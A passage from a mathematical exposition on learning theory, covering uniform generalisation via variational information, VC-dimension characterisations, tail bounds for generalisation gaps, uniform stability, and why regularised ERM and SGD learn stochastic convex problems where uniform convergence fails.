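for every distribution. For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this is $\sqrt{2\ln(20{,}001)/10{,}000} \approx 0.045$, even if the thresholds have unlimited precision.

The growth function counts labellings, whereas $J$ concerns every loss we could compute from the hypothesis. In general, infinitely many hypotheses produce the same labelling but can differ on other losses. The fixed order leaves one hypothesis for each labelling of the $2m$ examples, so counting labellings also counts the remaining hypotheses.

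Alabdulmohsin's own proof applies the union bound to the same list of hypotheses. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $m \ge d$, the published rate is

$$C \;\le\; \frac{3}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{1 + d\,\ln(2em/d)}{m}}.$$

For 10,000 examples, this is about 0.065 for thresholds and about 0.13 for linear separators with 10 input features ($d=11$). The last line of the published proof drops a factor of $\sqrt2$ from the second term, but the bound is still correct because Robert Serfling's inequality for sampling without replacement is sharper than the one in the proof by more than enough to compensate.

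Steinke and Zakynthinou's *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* gives a parallel result, that some ERM for a class of VC dimension $d$ has a CMI of at most $d\ln m + 2$, but not every ERM does. The paper also bounds CMI for sample compression, where a learner works out its hypothesis from only $k$ of the training examples. Given the $2m$ examples, such a learner has at most $(2m)^k$ possible outputs, so its CMI is at most $k\ln(2m)$. The midpoint learner for thresholds needs only the two ends of the interval, so its CMI is at most 19.8 nats for 10,000 training examples. This gives $J \le 0.063$ for every distribution that some threshold labels without error. Alabdulmohsin reports that one can also use sample compression to prove that every learnable class has a learner that generalises uniformly.

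The fixed order limits $J$ but not the information that the hypothesis carries about the whole sample. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), by Bassily, Moran and colleagues, proves that every ERM that returns a threshold reveals at least on the order of $(\log\log N)/m^2$ bits about its sample, for some distribution on $N$ possible inputs. For 64-bit inputs, $\log_2\log_2 N$ is only 6, so with 10,000 examples the bound is below one millionth of a bit. The bound grows without limit as $N$ increases, though extremely slowly, whereas the $J$ of the ordered ERM is at most 0.045 for every $N$.

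*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Empirical Risk Minimization with Applications to Model Selection* (Alabdulmohsin, 2018) states that a class has an ERM with vanishing "mutual information" exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The term there refers to variational information with a single training example. The claim would be false for ordinary mutual information with the whole sample, and thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, are a counterexample.

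### What the Axiom of Choice contributes

The rule "return the smallest threshold that fits" does not define a learner under the usual order of the real numbers, because that order is not a well-ordering. The thresholds with zero training error lie strictly above the largest negative input, and there is no smallest number strictly above it.

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904 that every set has a well-ordering if we accept the Axiom of Choice. By this axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if we can't describe the function. With such a function we can pick a first hypothesis, then a second from those that remain, and continue past infinity until none are left. Alabdulmohsin uses Zermelo's theorem to cover every class of finite VC dimension, including those for which nobody knows an explicit well-ordering.

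The theorem guarantees that an order exists, but it doesn't provide one that we could program. A learner based on an arbitrary well-ordering may also depend on its sample so irregularly that its errors have no well-defined probabilities. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) analyses the same learner, restricted to hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly, and offers two ways round this problem. We can assume that there are only countably many inputs, or try to design a suitable order by hand.

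Such a learner is easy to design for thresholds. It can list the fractions between 0 and 1 as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, ..., and return the first one with the lowest training error. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, so the learner always finds an ERM. If the true threshold is 1/2, it returns 1/2 for practically every sample, and $J$ is practically 0. A similar list of separators with rational coefficients works for linear classifiers. Alabdulmohsin also points out that every hypothesis on a computer is a finite string of bits, which we can read as a non-negative integer. The usual order of these integers is a well-ordering, so the axiom of choice isn't needed.

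### Why an infinite VC dimension rules this out

For binary classification, the converse also holds: if the VC dimension is infinite, no ERM has a vanishing learning capacity. The earlier argument against learning such a class, with one coin flip for the label of each shattered point, shows this too. With $d$ shattered points in place of $2m$, an ERM has zero training error, and each point is missing from the sample with probability $(1-1/d)^m$. Under at least one labelling, the ERM's expected error is therefore at least half that probability, so

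$$C \;\ge\; \frac12\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)^m.$$

If the VC dimension is infinite, we can make $d$ as large as we like, so the capacity is at least 1/2 at every sample size. Together with the ordered ERM, this gives Alabdulmohsin's result that, under the Axiom of Choice, a class of binary classifiers has an ERM whose learning capacity tends to 0 if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

If $d$ is finite, this lower bound soon becomes negligible. It is 0.18 for $d = m = 10{,}000$, but for $d = 11$ and the same sample size it is about $10^{-414}$. We get a much better one by making the labels noisy, with a fresh coin flip for each example instead of one for each point. Every hypothesis then has a true error of exactly 1/2. The ERM predicts the more frequent label at each point, and each point has about $m/d$ examples. By the calculation for the fair coin, its training error is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi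 m/d}$ below 1/2, so

$$C \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi m}}$$

if $m$ is much larger than $d$. For $d = 11$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.013. It has the same form as the upper bound for the ordered ERM, apart from constants and a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(m/d)}$.

Both lower bounds apply only to ERMs, since a learner that always returns the same classifier has a capacity of 0 on any class. The proof of the first bound assumes zero training error. Without that assumption, the same argument shows that the expected training error and $J$ add up to at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)^m$ under some labelling. If the VC dimension is infinite, a learner with a small $J$ must therefore have a training error of almost 1/2 on some data that a hypothesis in its class labels perfectly, as the constant learner does.

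The restriction to binary classification also matters. In the subset problem, the shop that stocks everything is an ERM with $J = 0$, however large the VC dimension. In binary classification, a prediction that is right for one label is wrong for the other, so no classifier can dominate the rest.

### The concept class that a learner induces

We can also ask which class must have uniform convergence for a given learner to generalise uniformly. In the 2015 paper, Alabdulmohsin assigns to each output $h$ the function

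$$c_h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_h(z) \ge D(z), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $D_h$ is the distribution of a random training example given the output $h$. This is the best membership test from the definition of $J$. The functions $c_h$ for all outputs $h$ form the concept class that the learner induces. If this class has VC dimension $v$ and $m > v + 1$, then

$$J \;\le\; \frac{4 + \sqrt{v\,(1 + \ln 2m)}}{\sqrt{2m}}.$$

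The proof uses the identity of $J$ with the expected gap of a single loss, $\ell^* = 1 - c_h$. The gap of the $h$ that the learner returns is at most the largest gap in the family, so ordinary uniform convergence for $\ell^*$ bounds $J$. Uniform convergence therefore implies uniform generalisation, provided it holds for this loss.

For the learner that returns the fraction of heads in $m$ coin flips, the induced class has three functions, one that accepts only heads, one that accepts only tails, and one that accepts both. No function rejects both, so the VC dimension is 1. For 10,000 flips the bound is about 0.05, while $J$ is at most 0.004. The shop that stocks everything learns nothing about its customers, so its induced class contains a single function and has VC dimension 0. For the threshold that contains its sample, $c_h$ accepts the numbers hidden in $h$, so the induced class has VC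 dimension at least $m$ and the theorem does not apply.

Unlike the VC dimension of a hypothesis class, the induced dimension depends on the distribution, because $D_h$ does. To bound the learning capacity this way, we therefore need a limit on $v$ that holds for every distribution. The induced dimension is also defined for regression and clustering, which need not involve any yes-or-no questions.

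In the 2020 paper, Alabdulmohsin lists several open questions about the induced dimension. One is when a small $J$ implies a small induced dimension, which it does not in general. Suppose a learner publishes its whole sample in one run out of a thousand and returns nothing otherwise. On continuous data its $J$ is 0.001, but the rare runs alone give the induced class a VC dimension of at least $m$. Another open question is whether the VC dimension of the 0–1 loss that an ERM minimises is usefully related to the dimension of the class that the ERM induces. For thresholds, any such relation would have to depend on how the ERM breaks ties, because the ERM that hides its sample minimises a loss of VC dimension 1.

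## What does an average guarantee say about one training run?

Uniform generalisation bounds an average over samples, but most people train a model once. Markov's inequality cannot turn a small expected gap into a guarantee for one run, because it applies only to non-negative quantities and the gap can be negative.

### A gap of one half on every run

Alabdulmohsin constructs a learner whose expected gap is zero, although the gap is 1/2 in absolute value on every run. The inputs are continuous, and a fixed rule determines their correct labels. The learner memorises its sample and tosses a fair coin. On heads it returns a predictor that is right on every training input, and on tails one that is wrong on every training input. Both predictors guess at random on all other inputs, so the true error is always 1/2. The training error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the gap is either 1/2 or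 −1/2 and averages to zero.

This learner does not generalise uniformly, because a parametric loss may depend on the coin toss, which is part of the hypothesis. In the 2016 version of the argument, Alabdulmohsin uses a loss that reverses the predictions after tails and then counts the errors. With this loss, the training error is 0 on every run and the true error is still 1/2, so the gap no longer cancels when averaged over runs. The variational information $J$ is 1, since the hypothesis also reveals the whole sample.

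### Adding a label to the hypothesis

The same trick seems to work for any learner. Fix a parametric loss $\ell$ and a threshold $t$, and attach a label $k$ to the hypothesis: "high" if the true risk exceeds the training risk by at least $t$, "low" if it falls short by at least $t$, and "neither" otherwise. Define a new loss that equals $\ell$ if the label is high, $1-\ell$ if it is low, and 0 if it is neither. The new gap is never negative, and it is at least $t$ whenever the old gap was at least $t$ in size. The new loss is parametric for the pair $(h,k)$, so its expected gap is at most the variational information $J(\hat z;(h,k))$ between that pair and a random training example $\hat z$. Therefore

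$$\Pr(|\text{gap}| \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{J(\hat z;(h,k))}{t}.$$

It remains to bound the effect of the label on $J$. Alabdulmohsin proves a chain rule for this purpose:

$$J(\hat z;(h,k)) \;\le\; J(\hat z;h) + J(\hat z;k \mid h).$$

The last term is the average over $h$ of the total variation distance between the joint distribution of $\hat z$ and $k$ given $h$ and the product of their separate distributions given $h$. The proof compares the joint distribution $P(\hat z,h,k)$ and the product $P(\hat z)P(h,k)$ with an intermediate distribution, $P(\hat z,h)P(k\mid h)$. The distance from the joint distribution to the intermediate one is $J(\hat z;k\mid h)$. The distance from the intermediate distribution to the product is $J(\hat z;h)$, because both contain the factor $P(k\mid h)$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the joint distribution to the product is at most the sum of these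 two distances.

If $h$ were independent of the sample, the label would be an output with three possible values, learned from $m$ independent examples, and the bound for finite classes would give $J(\hat z;k\mid h) \le \sqrt{\ln 3/(2m)}$. Alabdulmohsin adds $\tfrac52 J$ to correct for the fact that $h$ does depend on the sample, and arrives at

$$\Pr(|\text{gap}| \ge t) \;\le\; \frac1t\left[\frac72\,J + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 3}{2m}}\,\right].$$

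(The 2016 paper has $\tfrac52$ in place of $\tfrac72$.) The learner that returns the fraction of heads in $m = 10{,}000$ fair coin flips has a $J$ of 0.004. For $t = 0.1$ the formula gives 0.21. The gap under any parametric loss is at most the distance between the observed fraction and the true probability, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and gives about $3\cdot10^{-87}$.

Here the formula is false as a statement about $J$ under one distribution. The correction accounts for how conditioning on $h$ changes the distribution of one training example, but the bound for finite classes also requires the examples to be independent of one another, which may not hold given $h$.

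### A learner with J = 0 and a large gap

*Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) gives a counterexample. The examples are uniformly distributed bit strings, and $m$ is a power of 2. A hypothesis divides all the strings into blocks of $m$. The learner returns a random division in which its training sample is one of the blocks. (If the sample contains a repeated string, which is rare for long strings, the learner returns any division at random.) The loss of a string is 1 if its block contains an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

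All the training examples are in the same block, so the training loss is either 0 or 1. About half of the blocks are odd, so the true risk is close to 1/2, and for long strings the gap is close to 1/2 in size on almost every run. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the gap is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. Yet $J$ is exactly 0 because, given the division, every block is equally likely to be the sample, so a random training example is equally likely to be any string. For $m = 1{,}024$ and $t = 1/4$, Alabdulmohsin's formula would limit the probability of such a gap to 0.09.

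Attaching the training loss to the hypothesis adds only one bit, but that is enough to undo the guarantee. The bit reveals whether the sample is an odd or an even block, which rules out half of the strings and raises $J$ from 0 to about 1/2. This odd/even label depends so strongly on a single example because, given the division into blocks, one training example identifies the other $m-1$.

### The guarantee that survives

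The counterexample has $J = 0$ under one distribution, but the 2015 definition of uniform generalisation requires $J$ to be small under every distribution. Suppose the data are instead uniform over a pool of strings that is much larger than $m^2$ but a tiny fraction of all strings. The sample is then almost always the only block that lies entirely inside the pool. $J$ is close to 1 for this distribution, so the learning capacity is too.

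A similar pool shows that if the learning capacity tends to 0, the gap tends to 0 in probability for every distribution and every parametric loss. Suppose that under $D$ the absolute gap is at least $t$ with probability $p$, however large $m$ is. Draw a pool of $Km^2$ examples from $D$, and let the learner's $m$ examples be sampled uniformly with replacement from the pool. The sample contains a repeated draw with probability at most $1/(2K)$, and otherwise it is distributed like $m$ draws from $D$.

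The average loss of $h$ on the pool differs from its true risk under $D$ for two reasons. The training examples shift the pool average by the gap divided by $Km$, and the other pool members add noise with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt K\,m)$. The ratio of shift to noise does not depend on $m$, so someone who knows $D$ and the pool can guess the sign of the gap from $h$ with an advantage over chance of order $t/\sqrt K$. Replacing $\ell$ by $1-\ell$ according to this guess gives a parametric loss with an expected gap of order $pt^2/\sqrt K$, minus at most $1/(2K)$ for repeats and minus terms that vanish as $m$ grows. This is positive for large enough $K$, so the learning capacity $C$ cannot tend to 0. For large $m$, the best choice of $K$ gives a bound on $p$ of order $\sqrt C/t^2$, which is weaker than the published formula.

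Under a single distribution, we need to know more than $J$. If the training risk never exceeds the true risk, Markov's inequality applies and the probability of a gap of at least $t$ is at most $J/t$. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that their example violates this condition and that such violations are rare in practice. Markov's inequality also applies to an ERM's excess risk over the best hypothesis in its class, because this excess is never negative and averages at most $J$. For example, the ERM that breaks ties between thresholds by a fixed order has $J \le 0.045$, so its risk exceeds that of the best threshold by 0.1 or more on at most 45% of samples.

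Another option is to measure what the hypothesis reveals about the whole sample. The label has three values, so it adds at most $\ln 3$ nats to the mutual information $I(S;h)$. The examples are independent before we know $h$, and the label argument then goes through without the flaw:

$$\Pr(|\text{gap}| \ge t) \;\le\; \frac1t\sqrt{\frac{I(S;h)+\ln 3}{2m}}.$$

Alabdulmohsin proves this bound too, with $\ln 3$ rounded up to 2. The bound gives 0.18 for the coin average. In the counterexample, $I(S;h)$ is so large that the bound is vacuous.

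Information about pairs of examples is already enough. Harutyunyan and colleagues expand the squared gap into products of two examples' deviations from the true risk, and obtain

$$\mathbb E[\text{gap}^2] \;\le\; \frac1m + \frac1{m^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\sqrt{2\,I(h;z_i,z_j)}.$$

In their example, knowing $h$ gives no information about one string but a lot about two, since both must be in the same block. The bound is loose, however. For the coin average with 10,000 flips, it is 0.014 and the true value is 0.000025.

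### Why the tail can be heavy

Even for learners that satisfy $\Pr(|\text{gap}| \ge t) \le J/t$, the factor $1/t$ cannot be improved without further assumptions. Alabdulmohsin's example is a learner that outputs a fraction $t$ of its training examples with probability $q$ and outputs nothing otherwise. Suppose the data are continuous and the loss is 1 on the examples in the output and 0 elsewhere. The true risk is then 0, and the training loss is $t$ whenever the learner outputs examples, so $J = tq$ and the probability of a gap of $t$ is $q = J/t$.

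With 10,000 examples, such a learner could publish 1,000 of them in 4% of its runs. Its $J$ is 0.004, the same as for the coin average. But it has a gap of 0.1 in those runs, whereas the coin average has a gap that large with probability below $3\cdot10^{-87}$. Any bound that depends only on $J$ and $m$ is the same for both.

### Exponential tails from uniform stability

Uniform stability gives much thinner tails, but only for one loss. For a $\beta$-uniformly stable learner and a loss in $[0,1]$, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

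$$L_D(h)-L_S(h) \;\le\; \Big(4\beta+\frac1m\Big)\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}+2\beta.$$

Replacing one training example changes the loss on any point by at most $\beta$. It therefore changes the gap by at most $2\beta + 1/m$, where $2\beta$ comes from the change in the hypothesis and $1/m$ from the replaced term in the average. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that no single input can change by much, then keeps the gap close to its mean with high probability. For the average of 10,000 coin flips under squared loss, $\beta$ is at most 0.0002. The probability of a gap of at least 0.1 is then at most 0.086, and the bound for a gap of at least 0.3 is about $2\cdot10^{-10}$. A bound inversely proportional to the size of the gap would fall only by a factor of 3.

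The weakness is the term $\beta\sqrt m$. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that many convex learning problems need $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt m$ to reach the best expected error, which makes the 2002 bound vacuous. They proved a new bound, which later papers improved. The table leaves out constants.

| Result | Bound on the gap | Rate in $m$ if $\beta = 1/\sqrt m$ |
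|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $(\beta\sqrt m+1/\sqrt m)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$ | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $\sqrt{(\beta+1/m)\ln(1/\delta)}$ | $m^{-1/4}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\beta\ln m\,\ln(m/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$ | $(\ln m)^2/\sqrt m$ |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019 | $\beta\ln m\,\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$ | $\ln m/\sqrt m$ |
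| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\beta\ln(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |

The 2018 proof uses a selection procedure from differential privacy. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improved the rate to within logarithmic factors of the sampling error of a fixed hypothesis.

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof and explained why the 2002 argument gives such a loose bound. Up to an error of $2\beta$, the gap is an average of $m$ terms, one per training example, and each term averages to zero over its own example. Replacing any other example changes the term by at most $2\beta$. The expected product of two different terms is therefore at most $4\beta^2$, so the terms are nearly uncorrelated if $\beta$ is small.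 The 2002 argument would give the same bound even if the parts of these terms that depend on the other examples were all copies of one random variable. Uniform stability thus limits how much pairs of examples interact, which $J$ does not do.

*Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removes the last factor of $\ln m$. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) also removes it and covers unbounded losses.

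In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed a $\beta$-stable learner whose gap is at least $\beta/4 + 1/(32\sqrt m)$ with probability at least 3/64, for a loss in $[0,1]$. Its predictions move slightly towards the training examples, which lowers the training loss by an amount of order $\beta$ and leaves the true risk unchanged. The $1/(32\sqrt m)$ term comes from the chance that the sample contains more easy examples than expected.

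Their result holds at one fixed probability, so it does not show how the gap must grow as $\delta$ shrinks. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, settled this by giving a stable learner whose gap matches the best upper bound, up to constants, for all $\delta$ down to $e^{-cm}$ for some constant $c$. The $\beta\ln(1/\delta)$ term is therefore unavoidable.

These theorems assume the learner makes no random choices. If we define stability through expected losses, as is usual for random learners, the coin-tossing memoriser has $\beta = 0$, because its loss on every point, averaged over its randomness, is 1/2 whatever the sample. The theorems then bound only the gap averaged over the learner's randomness. For this learner that average is zero, although the gap is 1/2 in size on every run. Feldman and Vondrák note that a guarantee for a single run of a random learner requires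 stability to hold with high probability over its random choices.

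## Where can a learner succeed when uniform convergence fails?

In binary classification, a learner can succeed on every distribution only if the class has uniform convergence. In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner can succeed on every distribution even when uniform convergence fails. The hypotheses are vectors $h$ of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions. For each example $z$, the loss $\ell(h,z)$ is convex in $h$ and 1-Lipschitz (moving $h$ by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $r$). Linear regression is an example if the loss is the absolute error $|\langle h,x\rangle - y|$ and the inputs $x$ have length at most 1. For each $z$, the loss varies by at most 2 over the ball, so shifting and halving it puts it in $[0,1]$. The excess risk of a hypothesis is its true risk minus that of $h^*$, the best vector in the ball.

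### A question that nobody answered

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study the problem of finding the centre of a distribution from incomplete observations. Imagine a survey with $d$ questions, of which each person answers only some. A hypothesis is a profile with one number per question, and its loss on a person is its distance from that person's answers, over the questions the person answered:

$$\ell(h,(x,\alpha)) = \sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_j\,(h_j - x_j)^2}.$$

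Here $x_j$ is the person's answer to question $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is 1 if the person answered it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose every answer is 0 and each person skips each question with probability 1/2. The best profile is $h=0$, with a true risk of 0. In a sample of $m$ people, the probability that nobody answered a given question is $2^{-m}$. If there are $d = 2^m$ questions, the probability that at least one has no answers is above 0.63. The profile with a 1 on that question and 0 elsewhere has zero training loss, but its true risk is 1/2. So uniform convergence fails, and an ERM may return this profile. With 20 people, about a million questions are enough. With infinitely many questions, a sample of any finite size almost surely leaves some question unanswered.

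Another ERM returns $h=0$, so we might blame the way the learner breaks ties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out, for infinitely many questions, by adding $0.01\sum_j 2^{-j}(h_j-1)^2$ to the loss. This term pulls every coordinate towards 1 and makes the minimiser of the training loss unique. Nothing opposes the pull on a question with no answers, so without the limit on length the minimiser would have a 1 there. By convexity, the minimiser inside the ball must then have length exactly 1. Its true risk is at least

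$$\mathbb E\sqrt{\sum_j\alpha_jh_j^2}\;\ge\;\mathbb E\sum_j\alpha_jh_j^2 \;=\; \tfrac12\|h\|^2 \;=\; \tfrac12,$$

because the sum is at most 1 and the square root of such a number is at least the number itself. The profile $h=0$ has a risk of only 0.01.

### Why a penalty on length helps

The regularised learner minimises the training loss plus a penalty,

$$R_S(h) = L_S(h) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2.$$

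The penalty makes this objective $\lambda$-strongly convex, so that moving a distance $r$ away from the minimiser raises it by at least $\lambda r^2/2$.

Replace one training example $z_i$ by $z_i'$, and let $r$ be the distance between the old minimiser $\hat h$ and the new one $\hat h'$. Moving from $\hat h$ to $\hat h'$ raises the old objective by at least $\lambda r^2/2$, and moving back raises the new objective by at least as much. The two objectives differ in the loss of only one example. When we add the two inequalities, everything else cancels:

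$$\lambda r^2 \;\le\; \frac1m\Big[\ell(\hat h',z_i)-\ell(\hat h,z_i)+\ell(\hat h,z_i')-\ell(\hat h',z_i')\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2r}{m}.$$

Therefore $r \le 2/(\lambda m)$, and because the loss is 1-Lipschitz, the learner is uniformly stable with $\beta = 2/(\lambda m)$. The dimension does not appear. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use strong convexity for one objective only, which gives $4/(\lambda m)$.)

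To get from stability to learning, we split the expected excess risk into two parts. Since $h^*$ does not depend on the sample, every learner satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)] - L_D(h^*) \;=\; g_\ell \;+\; \mathbb E\big[L_S(h)-L_S(h^*)\big].$$

The expected gap $g_\ell$ is at most $\beta \le 2/(\lambda m)$. The regularised learner's training loss exceeds that of $h^*$ by at most the penalty on $h^*$, which is at most $\lambda/2$. The expected excess risk is therefore at most $2/(\lambda m) + \lambda/2$, which equals $2/\sqrt m$ when $\lambda = 2/\sqrt m$. For an expected excess risk of 0.1, 400 examples suffice in any dimension, including infinite dimension.

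With this $\lambda$, $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt m$, the value at which the previous section compared the bounds in probability for stable learners.

In the survey with the extra pull towards 1, $\lambda = 0.1$ when 400 people are surveyed. The penalty then keeps coordinate $j$ of the minimiser at or below $0.2\cdot2^{-j}$, so the true risk is below 0.13, compared with at least 0.5 without the penalty.

A fixed cap on the length of $h$ would not work as well. If every answer is 0, the cap must shrink to 0 as the sample grows. But if everyone who answers the first question answers 1, and all other answers are 0, the best profile has length 1. Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, notes that no single cap suits both distributions. The penalty suits both because the training loss can outweigh it. When the answers to the first question are 1, the loss falls at a rate of about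 1/2 as $h_1$ rises to 1, while the penalty rises at a rate of at most 0.1.

The penalty does not restore uniform convergence. Even with the penalty included in the loss, the profile with a number $t$ on an unanswered question has a gap of $t/2$. So the ERM for the penalised loss learns even though uniform convergence fails, including among hypotheses close to the best one.

This is compatible with a theorem of Vapnik's, which states that learning by ERM is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence (training loss never far below true risk) once we exclude trivial cases. Vapnik had in mind cases like the shop that stocks everything, where one hypothesis beats the rest on every example. To exclude them, the theorem requires the lowest training loss to converge to the lowest true risk even after we discard all hypotheses with a true risk below any chosen level. The penalised survey fails that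 requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If $\lambda = 1/2$ and we discard profiles with a risk below 0.1, a profile with 0.2 on an unanswered question remains, and its training loss is only 0.01. Vapnik's condition therefore excludes more than trivial cases, since the survey's answers could be anything and no profile beats the rest on all of them.

### One pass over the data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also learns these problems in any dimension, without minimising a training loss. It starts at $h_1 = 0$ and uses each example once. At step $t$ it computes the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on $z_t$, moves to $h_t - \eta g_t$, and rescales the result to length 1 if it is outside the ball. It returns the average of $h_1,\dots,h_m$.

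Rescaling can only bring a vector closer to $h^*$, and $g_t$ has length at most 1, so

$$\|h_{t+1}-h^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|h_t-h^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle g_t,h_t-h^*\rangle + \eta^2.$$

By convexity, $\ell(h_t,z_t)-\ell(h^*,z_t)$ is at most $\langle g_t,h_t-h^*\rangle$. Adding up the inequalities, and using the fact that $h_1$ is within distance 1 of $h^*$, we get

$$\sum_{t=1}^m\big[\ell(h_t,z_t)-\ell(h^*,z_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta m}{2} \;=\; \sqrt m \qquad\text{for } \eta = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

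The vector $h_t$ depends only on earlier examples, so its loss on $z_t$ is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. The expected excess risk, averaged over $t$, is therefore at most $1/\sqrt m$. By convexity, the same bound holds for the averaged vector, so 100 examples are enough for an expected excess risk of 0.1. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) lists a stable form of gradient descent on the whole training loss as a third learner that needs far fewer examples than ERM does in general.

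### Three sample sizes

The survey requires a dimension exponential in the sample size. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that a dimension of $6m$ is enough. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it contains at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors whose inner products with one another are at most 1/2. In Feldman's problem these vectors take the place of the survey's questions. Each example is a random half $V$ of them, with the loss

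$$\ell(h,V) = \max\Big\{\tfrac12,\; \max_{w\in V}\langle w,h\rangle\Big\}.$$

A listed vector has a loss of 1 on examples that contain it and 1/2 on the others, so its true risk is 3/4. If $m \le d/6$, then with probability above 1/2 some listed vector is in none of the training examples. That vector has a training loss of 1/2, the lowest possible, but its excess risk is 1/4 because the origin has a true risk of 1/2. For 20 examples, this construction needs 120 dimensions instead of a million.

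The table gives the number of examples that guarantees an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, without constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | $d=10^6$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence over the ball | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |
| Low excess risk for every ERM | $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ |
| Low excess risk for SGD or regularised ERM | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |

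Feldman's example explains the factor $d$ in the first two rows. The training loss of each listed vector behaves like an average of $m$ coin flips, and among $2^{d/6}$ such averages some deviate by about $\sqrt{d/m}$. Uniform convergence therefore needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For ERM, Feldman includes each vector in $V$ with probability $2\varepsilon$ instead of 1/2. A vector missing from the sample then has an excess risk of only $\varepsilon$, but it takes more examples for every vector to appear. ERM can fail with up to $d/(32\varepsilon)$ examples. For the numbers in the table this is about 312,000, so missing constants do not explain the difference from SGD's 100 examples.

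Feldman could not determine whether ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) proved that it does in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*. Their explanation is that distinguishing a coin with heads probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ from one with $1/2-\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips, but distinguishing probabilities of $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ flips.

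The second kind of coin appears when we subtract from each loss its linear approximation at $h^*$:

$$B_z(h) = \ell(h,z)-\ell(h^*,z)-\langle\nabla\ell(h^*,z),\,h-h^*\rangle.$$

$B_z(h)$ is non-negative because the losses are convex. If the losses are also smooth and $h^*$ lies strictly inside the ball, the gradients at $h^*$ average to zero over the distribution, so the mean of $B_z(h)$ is the excess risk of $h$. If that mean is at least $2\varepsilon$, the probability that the sample average of $B_z(h)$ falls below $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $\varepsilon m$. A grid of about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points covers the ball, and a union bound over it requires $m$ to be of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. The linear parts of the losses contribute the sample average of the gradients at $h^*$. Its expected squared length is at most $1/m$ in any dimension, which adds the term $1/\varepsilon^2$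 to the required sample size. Carmon and colleagues extend the argument to losses that are not smooth and to minimisers on the boundary of the ball.

Feldman's lower bound also holds for smooth losses, with an excess risk of 1/128, and for losses that can be evaluated in time proportional to $d$. It still holds after adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. That penalty is not strongly convex, and stability came from strong convexity.

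If we drop the Lipschitz condition and require only that the loss stay in $[0,1]$, ERM can fail in two dimensions at every sample size. Feldman spaces many points evenly on a circle and gives each example a loss that is zero except for narrow spikes at some of those points. With enough points, there is always one where no training example's loss has a spike, and ERM may return it. Other algorithms solve such problems on a ball with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

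The differences between the rows of the table disappear without convexity. In *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) show that for general Lipschitz losses on the ball, uniform convergence, ERM and the best possible learner all need about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. They first subtract each loss's value at the origin, because adding a large random constant to the loss would ruin uniform convergence without changing which hypothesis is best.

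### When every minimiser overfits

In Feldman's example the origin is also an ERM, and it has the lowest possible true risk. Feldman asked whether, in a dimension proportional to the sample size, the minimiser could be unique and still overfit. A further question was whether its training loss could be noticeably lower than that of every hypothesis with low true risk. If so, ordinary optimisation methods might easily find the bad solution. The survey gives an example with a unique minimiser that overfits, but the example needs exponentially many dimensions, and some hypotheses with low true risk have a training loss exponentially close to the minimum.

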